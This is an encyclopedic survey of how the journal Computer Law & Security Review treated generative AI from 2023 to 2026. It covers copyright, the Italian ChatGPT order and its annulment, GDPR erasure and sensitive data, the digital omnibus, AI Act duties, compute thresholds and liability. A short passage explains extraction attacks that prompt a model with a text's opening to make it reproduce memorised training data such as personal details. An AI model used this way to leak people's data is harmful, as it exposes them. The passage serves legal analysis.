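# Generative AI in the journal Computer Law & Security Review, 2023 to 2026

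## The journal and the legal questions raised by ChatGPT

*Computer Law & Security Review* (CLSR) is a peer-reviewed technology law journal published by Elsevier. Since 2023 it has carried articles on generative AI, meaning computer models that produce text, images, sound or video on request. The best-known product is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Developers take much of that training text from the web, usually without asking the people who wrote it or the people it concerns.

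European lawyers had to work out how laws older than ChatGPT applied to it, including whether a company may copy the web to train a model and who pays when a wrong answer causes damage. These questions became practical in March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The EU was still negotiating its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of the work in CLSR therefore deals with law that was changing while the authors wrote.

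According to Elsevier's description of *Computer Law & Security Review*, the journal has appeared since 1985, and its founding editor, Steve Saxby, handed over to Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon and retired in 2018. She has since stepped down too, and the University of Southampton's *Professor Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon* lists her as honorary consulting editor. The editor-in-chief is now Henry Pearce, a senior lecturer in internet law, according to his staff profile, Queen Mary University of London's *Dr Henry Pearce*. He was still deputy editor in November 2024, when he gave a seminar at Cambridge on *Brexit and Data Protection Law*, so he became editor-in-chief after that.

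Expert referees review the research articles, which normally run from 6,000 to 15,000 words. Opinion pieces appear as comment and can be as short as 2,000 words. The editors ask for legal argument that goes beyond accurate description of the law. The journal also runs regular news columns for practitioners, which together cover more than twenty jurisdictions: an EU update from the law firm DLA Piper, "European National News" by Nick Pantlin and "Asia-Pacific Developments" by Gabriela Kennedy. It publishes special issues as well. Leiden University's *eLaw publishes editorial for CLSR Special Issue on Law and Technology* (2026) announced the completion of one with nine contributions, which grew out of a June 2024 conference and covers themes including AI governance, data protection, disinformation and remedies for harm from AI.

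### How much the journal has published on generative AI

The number of titles containing "generative AI" is a simple measure of the journal's interest. Seven volumes, from July 2023 to early 2025, have nine such titles among about 200 entries, including columns and editorials. The count uses the contents lists of the bibliographic database dblp for volumes 49, 50, 52, 54 and 56, and those of KB, the Dutch national library, for volumes 53 and 55.

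| Volume | Date | Articles | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | July 2023 | 0 | |
| 50 | September 2023 | 0 | |
| 52 | 2024 | 2 | Payment to authors for training; fraud by chatbots |
| 53 | 2024 | 1 | China's interim rules on generative AI |
| 54 | 2024 | 1 | China's choice of regulatory model |
| 55 | 2024 | 3 | EU law in four areas; copyright in training; use in the courts |
| 56 | 2025 | 2 | The AI Act and copyright; the right to copy |

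Four of the nine articles are about copyright, the most common subject. *The forgotten creator* (Geiger and Iaia, 2024) discusses payment to authors, and *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act* (Quintais, 2025) discusses the new European rules. Kaigeng Li compares American and EU law on training, and Weijie Huang and Xi Chen reconsider what the right to copy means for generative AI. Two articles are about China, one by Sara Migliorini and one by Huijuan Dong and Junkai Chen. Maarten Herbosch writes about fraud by chatbots, and Irina Carnat about the risks of generative AI for the judiciary. *Generative AI in EU law* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) has the widest scope, covering liability, privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity.

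None of the nine articles is about data protection alone, although the first big clash between a European regulator and OpenAI was over data protection. This is partly because the selection test is crude. It excludes Pierre Dewitte's article on companion chatbots and data protection by design, in volume 54, because the title does not contain "generative AI". It also excludes two articles on sexual deepfakes, by Beatriz Kira and Can Yavuz, and one by Mauricio Figueroa-Torres on "ghostbots" and mourning. Including these four would bring the total to thirteen.

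Either figure is a minimum for the whole period. The journal had reached volume 60 by 2026, and the Chinese database CQVIP includes both "Generative AI" and "Large Language Models" among its keywords. In a later paper, *Principles for the responsible application of Generative AI* (2025), Roger Clarke objected to the "bullish atmosphere" in writing about the technology. He derived twenty characteristics of text-based generative AI from how it works, and applied to it principles he had first formulated for AI of all kinds.

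The late start is probably due to the time it takes to write a long article and get it through peer review. Even an author who began when ChatGPT came out would have been early to finish by mid-2023.

### Three articles and the method they share

One of the three works that matter most for European law is by Geiger and Iaia (volume 52, article 105925), who asked what the law should give authors whose works are used as training material. They argued for a statutory remuneration right, which would entitle authors to payment by law, even without an agreement with the AI company.

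Claudio Novelli, Federico Casolari, Philipp Hacker, Giorgio Spedicato and Luciano Floridi (volume 55, article 106066) asked whether existing and proposed EU legislation was adequate for generative AI, particularly LLMs. They found gaps in all four areas they examined and proposed changes in each, including a special exemption in data protection law for AI training and an explicit mention of generative AI in the EU's rules on product cybersecurity.

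João Pedro Quintais (volume 56, article 106107) asked what the AI Act changes in EU copyright law. He concluded that its copyright rules mostly concern the training of models, leave several points unclear and fail to secure fair pay for authors and performers. He looked mainly to collective licensing and collective bargaining to secure that pay.

Academic lawyers call this kind of work doctrinal. The author reads statutes and judgments closely to see whether their words cover a new set of facts. Where they do not, or where two laws do not fit together, the author proposes a better reading or an amendment. Novelli and colleagues, for example, compared the draft of the EU's new Product Liability Directive with the AI Act. Under the draft, a company facing a plausible claim must disclose relevant evidence, whatever kind of AI system is involved. The AI Act, however, requires automatic record-keeping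 only for "high-risk" systems. A company whose language model is not high-risk could therefore have to disclose evidence from records it was not required to keep. The draft also did not specify what kind of information the company must disclose, and Novelli and colleagues urged legislators to fill that gap promptly.

Quintais was more reserved about reform. He said he aimed to interpret the existing framework, and he mostly left out foreign law.

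Work of this kind is good at finding a mismatch between two laws, because anyone can check the result against the texts. It is much weaker as a prediction, because lawyers can read the same words differently and only a court can make one reading binding. Quintais regarded it as "mostly settled" that training AI models counts as text and data mining, the automated analysis for which EU copyright law has an exception, but he cited an article by Tim Dornis that argues the opposite.

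A reading of statutes also cannot show how often a harm occurs, whether companies obey a rule or whether an amendment would work. For such facts, doctrinal authors depend on other people's research, which does not always fit their subject. Novelli and colleagues opened their discussion of liability by citing a finding that 33% of firms see liability for damage as the top external obstacle to adopting AI, "especially for LLMs". The figure comes from a European Commission report of 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and as they acknowledged in a footnote, the survey covered the broader category of natural language processing. It is weak evidence of what firms thought of LLMs in 2024. The claim that firms are holding back from LLMs for fear of liability depends on this figure, but their argument about the mismatch between the two laws does not.

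CLSR has also published the same complaint about legal scholarship. *Mapping the empirical literature of the GDPR's (In-)effectiveness* (Wenlong Li, Zihao Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed empirical research on EU data protection law from 1995 to March 2022. It found modest, scattered evidence and a "striking disconnect" between that evidence and the debate among lawyers and regulators, which is mostly about abstract principles.

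The journal publishes empirical work, including at least one experiment with a generative model. In *Fine-tuning GPT-3 for legal rule classification*, Liga and Robaldo (2023) used GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT. They fine-tuned it, meaning they trained the finished model further for one task, to distinguish between rules that impose an obligation, rules that grant a permission and "constitutive" rules, such as definitions. The rules came from the text of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which earlier research had annotated in a machine-readable format. GPT-3 classified them better than earlier systems had. The experiment tested a language model as a tool for lawyers and did not test whether AI companies comply with the law.

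None of the nine titles in the count suggests a study of compliance by the makers of language models either. Such studies are possible. In volume 56, for example, Leon Xiao used the advertising archives of Meta and TikTok to look for illegal advertisements for loot boxes, the paid random prizes in video games.

### From training data to output

Following the legal arguments requires a rough idea of how an LLM is made. The developer first collects text, much of it by scraping, the automatic copying of web pages in bulk. Software splits the text into short units called tokens, and the model then predicts the next token, billions of times over. After each round, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. The result is a very large file of weights, which does not store the web pages as pages.

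A user types a prompt, and the model computes a continuation, one token at a time. Most services add some randomness to the choice of token, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Novelli and colleagues traced much of the legal difficulty to this unpredictability and to the enormous range of things people can ask. An LLM has no single purpose to judge it against, whereas older AI models mostly returned a score or a label for one defined task, and a lawyer could ask whether the score was right.

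Quintais grouped the copyright questions into those about the input, the model and the output. The developer copies works at the input stage, when collecting them. At the output stage, a user may receive something that closely resembles a protected work. The model stage is the hardest, because it is not obvious what a file of weights contains.

The difficulty there is memorisation. A model mostly learns general patterns, but it can also reproduce some passages of its training data word for word, especially those that occur many times in the data. This can happen by accident, in an answer to an ordinary question, or through a deliberate extraction attack. In such an attack, somebody enters the opening of a text, or another carefully chosen prompt, to make the model continue with the original.

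There is no serious doubt that memorisation occurs, but its extent varies from model to model. PPC Land's *Study large language models qualify as personal data* (2025) reported on a paper by Henrik Nolte, Michèle Finck and Kristof Meding of the University of Tübingen, who wrote that most LLMs memorise some of their training data, even if only a small fraction. Because the training data is so large, a small fraction can still include somebody's telephone number or the full text of a poem. Memorisation therefore raises the legal questions of whether a model itself contains personal data and whether it contains a copy of a protected work. If it contains either, the law may apply to the file of weights and to everyone who passes that file on, as well as to the original scraping.

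### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained component, and a system is a usable product built around it, with an interface, filters and often a connection to other software. GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system, and other companies can put the same model into systems of their own. The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many different tasks and fit into many products. LLMs are the typical case.

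The Act also distinguishes providers, which place a model or system on the EU market, from deployers, which use a system professionally. OpenAI is the provider of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. A software company that builds a medical chatbot on GPT-4 and sells it under its own name is the provider of that chatbot, and a hospital that uses the chatbot is a deployer. Someone who uses ChatGPT privately, for example to find a recipe, is neither.

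Most duties under the Act fall on providers, so it matters who counts as one. Quintais pointed to LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets which commercial developers later use for training. The Act does not apply to LAION's data mining unless LAION also provides a model. Data protection law has a similar problem. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter on the EU institutions' code-sharing platform, attributes it to the structure of the industry, in which a few large corporations develop the models and many other businesses use them through an interface. Responsibility is divided among these companies, and it can be hard to tell which duties each one has.

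An EU regulation, such as the AI Act or the GDPR, applies directly, with the same wording, in every member state. A directive sets a result that each member state must write into its own law, so national versions can differ. The EU's rules on copyright and on defective products are in directives, so a German court deciding a copyright case about AI training applies Germany's version. Enforcement can vary even under a regulation. Each country has its own authority to enforce the GDPR, and in the spring of 2023 those authorities did not all respond to ChatGPT in the same way.

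## Personal data: from the Italian order against ChatGPT to the present

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), acted first. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed users' personal data and chat queries. Ten days later the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy while the authority investigated. He used an urgency procedure that let him act without the rest of the board.

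Under the GDPR, personal data is any information about an identifiable person, and almost anything a company does with it counts as processing, including collecting and storing it. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) sets out four findings by the authority, known as the Garante. OpenAI did not inform the people whose data it collected. It had no proper legal basis for using that data to train its models. ChatGPT's statements about people were not always accurate. OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over. The Garante concluded that OpenAI had infringed Articles 5 (general principles, including accuracy), 6 (legal basis), 8 (children's consent), 13 (information) and 25 (data protection by design).

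OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, since a chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user types. It then offered to cooperate, and its managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. The conditions for a return are in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which lists nine measures. OpenAI had to complete seven of them by 30 April:

- It had to publish a notice explaining how it trained its models, addressed to non-users as well as users.
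- Both groups needed a way to object to training and a way to have false statements about them corrected. If correction was technically impossible, OpenAI had to erase the data.
- For training on users' chats, OpenAI could no longer rely on its contract with them. It had to choose between consent and legitimate interests, the GDPR ground that allows processing without consent if the person's rights do not outweigh the company's interest.
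- Users in Italy had to see the notice and state their age before they could use the service again.

The remaining two measures were a plan for proper age verification and a media campaign telling Italians that OpenAI had probably collected their data. ChatGPT returned at the end of April. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* mentions a new form that let people in the EU opt out of having their data used for training.

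The order had critics from the start. On 2 April the Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino complained, in a mailing-list message quoted by Benedetto (2023), that the order was issued without waiting for the Garante's board, supposedly because it was urgent, but gave no reasons for the urgency. The Garante could also have started with the milder power it used on 11 April, to order specific changes without halting the processing. It also acted alone, so ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy while people in France could still use it.

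The Garante's defence on coordination is fairly good, because OpenAI had no recognised establishment in the EU at the time, so no single authority was in charge and each was responsible for its own territory. Its defence on urgency is weaker, since the data leak was ten days old and the other complaints had applied since the launch in November. In the Garante's favour, the board ratified the order within nine days, the block lasted about a month, and OpenAI offered concrete changes only after the order.

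In CLSR, Novelli and colleagues used the case mainly to illustrate how serious a hurdle data protection is for generative AI. They said the order placed "particular emphasis on safeguarding minors", although only one of the four findings was about age. Their article came out too early to cover the fine.

### The fine and the Rome judgment

On 26 January 2024 the Garante formally notified OpenAI of its alleged infringements. It decided on 2 November to fine the company €15 million and announced the decision on 20 December. Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024) reported the central finding, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis.

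The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's challenge, contains the fullest account of the case. Besides the missing legal basis, the Garante had penalised OpenAI for not reporting the March 2023 leak to it, poor transparency, the lack of age checks and not running the media campaign as ordered. It did not penalise OpenAI for inaccuracy, one of the four original complaints. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

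In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision because the Garante had no longer been the competent authority. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, and the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's establishment on 15 February 2024. That was less than three weeks after the Garante's notice and almost nine months before its decision.

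The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that were complete before February 2024, and said it had sent the file on continuing infringements to Ireland. The judge, Damiana Colla, rejected the distinction. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. She added that if competence depended on the type of infringement, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew whether the authority could act. Other national authorities had already handed their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

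The judge decided the case on one of OpenAI's ten grounds and did not need to examine the rest. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, mistakenly described it as overturning the substance of the decision. The full reasons became available on 28 May, and PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) cites an analysis by the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who stress that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The ruling therefore does not settle whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training. On the judge's reading, a company from outside the EU can change its regulator during an investigation, provided it obtains recognition elsewhere before the final decision.

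### Consent and legitimate interests

Without a ruling on the merits, the legal arguments still depend on interpretations like that of Novelli and colleagues, who identified eight problems: the legal basis for training, the legal basis for processing prompts, the duty to inform people, false output, leakage and erasure, automated decisions, the protection of minors, and the rule that companies should collect only the data they need for a stated purpose. Some of these are easier to resolve than others. When signing up, a user can consent to the processing of her own data but not that of a colleague she later describes in a prompt. For scraped data, the GDPR has an exception to the duty to inform each person where this would take disproportionate effort, but its application to commercial scraping is contentious.

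Training is harder to justify. All processing needs a legal basis under Article 6, the best known of which is consent. A developer that copies millions of web pages does not know in advance whose data is on them and could not realistically ask everyone. Consent must also be specific and informed, which is difficult when nobody can say what people will use the model for. Novelli and colleagues concluded that legitimate interests are the only remaining legal basis.

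That ground requires a balancing exercise in each case. Factors in the developer's favour include a socially useful application, safeguards such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), and whether people could reasonably expect the use. Somebody who posted on a forum in 2009 could hardly have expected the post to be used to train a chatbot. For older, narrower models, a developer could argue that training reveals nothing new about anyone. Novelli and colleagues thought this argument difficult to maintain for generative AI, because millions of people use the models and some users can extract personal data from them.

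The European Data Protection Board addressed the same question in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority. It accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interests, provided that the interest is lawful, the processing is necessary and the rights and interests of the people whose data is used do not override it. The CLSR article reaches the same conclusion about the legal basis, and under both the result depends on the individual case. The Garante had also accepted legitimate interests as a possible basis in April 2023, at least for users' chats. It later punished OpenAI for failing to settle on a basis before it began processing the data.

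### Sensitive data

A developer that passes the balancing exercise may still breach Article 9, which prohibits the processing of data about health, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and a few other matters unless a listed exception applies. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's tracking of people across the web, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 9 applies when processing allows such information to be revealed, even if the data do not refer to it directly.

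Novelli and colleagues applied this to training. What matters on their reading is whether the developer could infer a sensitive trait, even if it has no intention of doing so. A signed forum post asking about parking at a dialysis clinic does not mention an illness, but it says a good deal about the writer's health. Since machine learning is good at such inferences, much ordinary text could come under Article 9. (They include age among the protected categories, which is a mistake, as Article 9 does not mention it.)

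Article 9 has no general balancing test, so a developer cannot argue that the benefits outweigh the harm. Explicit consent is impractical for the reasons already given, and the research exception does not cover commercial use of the result. Novelli and colleagues did not discuss the exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public", which looks the most useful for scraping. It would cover a politician's post about her own faith but not a neighbour's post about the politician's illness, and a scraper cannot easily separate the two.

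Their reading is plausible but not certain. Facebook linked its tracking data to individual accounts, whereas a developer scraping the web is not usually trying to learn about a particular person. Novelli and colleagues said only that this difference is "arguably" irrelevant. Opinion 28/2024 does not resolve the question, because the Board expressly excluded sensitive data from its analysis.

They therefore proposed adding an exemption for AI training to Article 9 of the GDPR, with strong safeguards. They pointed to the AI Act, which already lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and to copyright law, which has an exception for text and data mining that the GDPR lacks. They had in mind socially beneficial uses, particularly in medicine, education and employment.

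### False statements about people

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but an LLM's output can contain false statements, known as hallucinations. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb complained to the country's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave false information about a public figure and that OpenAI could not correct it.

Novelli and colleagues expected courts and authorities to require correction only of significant errors. They cited the British data protection authority, which advises that an AI system need not be 100% statistically accurate, because people often do not take its output as fact. They also cited a 2013 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice on Google's autocomplete function, under which a search engine can be liable for defamatory suggestions if it did not take reasonable steps to prevent them. On this view, an invented quotation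 from a candidate during an election would require correction, but a wrong birthday might not. The noyb complaint was about a wrong date of birth, so the Austrian case tests this threshold.

The legal texts support the threshold less well than the paper suggests. Novelli and colleagues based it on Recital 39, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, which they read as requiring a balance with the rights of AI developers. Recital 39 requires "every reasonable step" to correct or delete inaccurate data and does not mention developers' rights. The balance with other rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, is in Recital 4. A better basis is Article 5, under which accuracy depends on the purpose of the processing. This helps a company whose chatbot writes fiction more than one that offers its chatbot as a way of finding things out.

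### Erasure and the model itself

The Garante treated erasure as the fallback where correction was impossible, but erasing data from an LLM may be no easier. Deleting a page from the training data doesn't remove its information from a model already trained on it. The model may also contain the same information in several forms, or other users' chats may reintroduce it. Novelli and colleagues called deletion from the dataset a superficial solution and said it was unclear how OpenAI could comply with erasure requests, as it claimed to do.

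They saw more promise in machine unlearning, a group of techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch. The techniques are complex, can leave traces of the data and may make the model worse at other things. In their 2023 CLSR paper on unlearning, *Algorithms that forget*, Bjørn Aslak Juliussen, Jon Petter Rui and Dag Johansen had noted that the GDPR gives companies little guidance on how to erase data, and that it is hard to establish whether one person's data has affected a model's weights at all.

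Novelli and colleagues also welcomed the setting that lets website owners block OpenAI's crawler, and thought it useful for the GDPR right to object. But that right belongs to the person the data is about, who often does not own the website.

The scope of the right to erasure depends on whether the model itself is personal data. The usual starting point is the 2016 *Breyer* judgment. The Court of Justice held that a dynamic IP address can be personal data for a website operator that cannot identify the visitor on its own, if the operator has means of identification that it is reasonably likely to use. Means that are illegal or need disproportionate effort do not count. Novelli and colleagues derived three steps from the judgment.

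Suppose a plumber once put her name and private telephone number on a local web page, and a model has memorised the line. The first step is to ask whether any technical method links the model's contents to her. An extraction attack that uses the opening words of the page does this. Novelli and colleagues compared the model to encrypted data and the attack to the key.

The second step is to ask whether the company holding the model is likely to use the method. A developer that runs extraction attacks to test its own model does use it, so the model is personal data for that developer. A hospital probably does not use it if it has downloaded the same model to summarise letters, forbids staff to run such attacks and blocks telephone numbers in the output. The model might therefore not be personal data for the hospital.

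The third step is to decide whether illegal methods count, for example when the only person likely to extract the number is a criminal who has broken into the hospital's network. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that they do not, and that LLMs generally do not contain personal data. Novelli and colleagues disagreed, because the GDPR would then fail people when they were under attack. The wording of *Breyer* favours Hamburg on this point. Novelli and colleagues' position also fits badly with their own second step, because the hospital's internal rules are of little use to it if a criminal's attack counts against it.

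If Hamburg is right, a company needs no legal basis under the GDPR to store the model or pass it on. The plumber can still complain about the training data and about any answer containing her number, but she has no claim over the model itself. If Novelli and colleagues are right, anyone who downloads or uses such a model may need a legal basis, and the plumber could in theory demand that the whole model be deleted. They did not welcome that result, given the cost and energy needed to train a replacement.

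Opinion 28/2024 is closer to them than to Hamburg. The Board said that models trained on personal data are not anonymous in every case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that the developer or anyone else could extract personal data from it is insignificant, taking into account all the means they are reasonably likely to use. A model that gives out the plumber's number in response to a simple prompt would fail that test. A later Court of Justice ruling, *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), supports the second step. The Court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone, and that for a recipient it depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The hospital could cite this ruling only if its safeguards prevent extraction. The plumber's data is not pseudonymised, because the model contains her name along with her number.

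### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle several of these questions by amending the GDPR, in a package known as the digital omnibus. A new Article 88c would confirm legitimate interests as a basis for developing and operating AI. Another provision would add an exception for sensitive data remaining in training material. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the new definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

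In April 2026 the member states' draft rejected Article 88c, and Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a negotiating position that brings the provision back as Article 88bis.

According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the text would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, and people would keep the right to object. Training material could contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if this was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties. The definition of personal data would stay the same, but under a new Article 25a, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify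 the people concerned. This is close to *EDPS v SRB*.

Critics and supporters read Article 88bis differently. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, with no real safeguards. According to KIberblick, the balancing test would still apply, because it is part of the GDPR provision the new article refers to. That is the more natural reading of the text as KIberblick reports it, although a company would certainly argue in court that the legislature had already decided the balance in the company's favour. noyb also counted Germany among the supporters, but Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text.

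The Council's text would give Novelli and colleagues only part of what they asked for. The exception for sensitive data would protect a developer that had scraped the dialysis post by accident, but not one that deliberately collects patient records to build a medical model. Medicine was among the fields Novelli and colleagues most wanted the exception to help. The duty to keep undeletable data out of the output is also much weaker than erasure, since the data would remain in the model.

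None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that.

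## General-purpose models under the AI Act, liability law and cybersecurity law

The Commission proposed an omnibus amending the AI Act alongside the data protection omnibus in November 2025. The AI Act omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems but left the main duties for general-purpose models unchanged. OpenAI therefore already has duties under the Act as the maker of an LLM, but a company that builds recruitment software on that LLM has until December 2027 to meet the high-risk rules.

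The Act has two sets of rules because the first draft did not fit LLMs. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified AI systems by their intended purpose, so software for ranking job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not, but an LLM can do both jobs. According to Novelli and colleagues, later drafts at first treated general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and then classified them by how customers used them. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for "foundation models" and stated that these duties did not make a model high-risk.

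The political agreement of December 2023 kept the separate treatment and added stricter duties for the most capable models. In a January 2024 working paper, Novelli and colleagues complained that the drafts used "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI" almost interchangeably. They wanted to drop "general-purpose AI", but the final Act dropped "foundation model" instead.

### The duties and when they apply

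The AI Act, as amended in July 2026, gives every provider of a general-purpose model four main duties, which are set out in the European Commission's online copy of *Article 53*. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and show this to the authorities on request. It must explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that want to build systems on it. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

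A provider that offers its model only through its own chatbot still has these duties. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company that builds its model into its own product on the EU market normally places the model on the market as well.

The AI Act places lighter duties on providers of openly licensed models, whose weights anyone may download, use and modify. Article 53(2) exempts them from both documentation duties but keeps the two copyright duties. Novelli and colleagues wrote almost the reverse, that these providers "need only meet technical documentation requirements". A developer who relied on their paper would write documents that the Act does not require and might neglect the copyright duties. A late change in the negotiations does not explain the mistake, because the earlier draft reproduced in Algolia's *Article 52c* already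 kept the copyright duties for open models.

The strictest duties apply to providers of models with systemic risk, whether or not the models are open. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Providers must test these models (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

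Several article numbers in the paper come from drafts of the AI Act. In the final Act, the compute threshold is in Article 51, not 52a, and the transition for older models is in Article 111(3), not 83(3). Codes of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply, are in Article 56, not 55.

The paper's account of the transition is also misleading. It says general-purpose models have 12 months from the Act's entry into force, "extended to 24 months" for models already on the market. But those older models have until 2 August 2027, three years after entry into force. The 24-month figure is right only if counted from August 2025, when the duties for new models began.

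The current timetable combines the dates given by the European Commission with the later ones in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) and AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
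| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models marketed before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Engineers usually estimate this number by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's weights) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Each weight needs six operations per token, with one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction and four more operations to work out how to adjust the weights.

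A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes out below the threshold:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

One with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens is well above it:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

These are roughly the sizes of two models in Meta's Llama 3 family. The smaller one would exceed the Act's compute threshold if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. This estimate covers only the main training run, but the Act counts cumulative training compute, so further training before release can also take a model past the threshold.

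Novelli and colleagues thought the amount of computation used to train a model was a poor proxy for its danger. They argued that risk also depends on the model's design, the quality of its training and what people use it for, and that several models may interact and fail together. They added that models trained with 10^23 or 10^24 operations, such as GPT-3 and Google's Bard, "can be equally risky", and that developers were making smaller models, such as Mixtral 8x7B from the French company Mistral, without losing much performance.

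GPT-3 is a weak example. Training its 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about 3% of the threshold. It could produce misinformation, but the systemic-risk rules are mainly for the most advanced models, and by 2024 GPT-3 was well behind them. The argument about use is also weaker than it looks, because the Act deals with use separately. Recruitment software, for example, can be high-risk even if its model took little computation to train.

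The point about smaller models is much stronger. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in December 2026 that much of the recent improvement in capabilities came from better algorithms, not only from more computation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he added that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

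The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, and is ten times the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below the Californian threshold but be five times over the European one. IT之家 reports that McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June, although it expects that threshold to affect it more than most competitors. The recent evidence therefore counts against relying on computation alone, but gives some support to the EU's threshold.

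A numerical threshold for training computation has practical advantages. A company can estimate how much computation it will use before training starts, while a model's dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after months of testing. An authority can check the figure against hardware records. The threshold also spares most small developers the strictest duties, because few companies can afford to train above it.

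Exceeding the computation threshold creates only a presumption. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a provider above the threshold can try to show that its model's capabilities do not justify the classification (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive. In their working paper, Novelli and colleagues acknowledged that the Commission could consider other factors but expected computation to be "crucial in practice". That is probably right for ordinary cases, since designating a model takes more work than applying a presumption.

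A fixed compute threshold will still become a worse proxy for capability if algorithms keep improving, because developers will need less computation to get the same results. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with such changes. As of July 2026, it was still 10^25 floating-point operations.

### Liability for damage

The AI Act imposes obligations on companies, but it does not give an injured person a right to compensation. On compensation, Novelli and colleagues examined two proposals the Commission made in September 2022, one to replace the Product Liability Directive of 1985 and one for a new AI Liability Directive.

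Suppose a company sells a household assistant built on an LLM, and the assistant tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off chlorine gas, which injures her. In a negligence claim, she must prove that the company was at fault and that its fault caused her injury. Under product liability, she does not have to prove fault, but she must show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her injury.

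The proposed product liability directive expressly included software and covered defects that arise when an AI system learns something after its release. The AI Liability Directive would have left national negligence law in place but made cases involving AI easier to prove.

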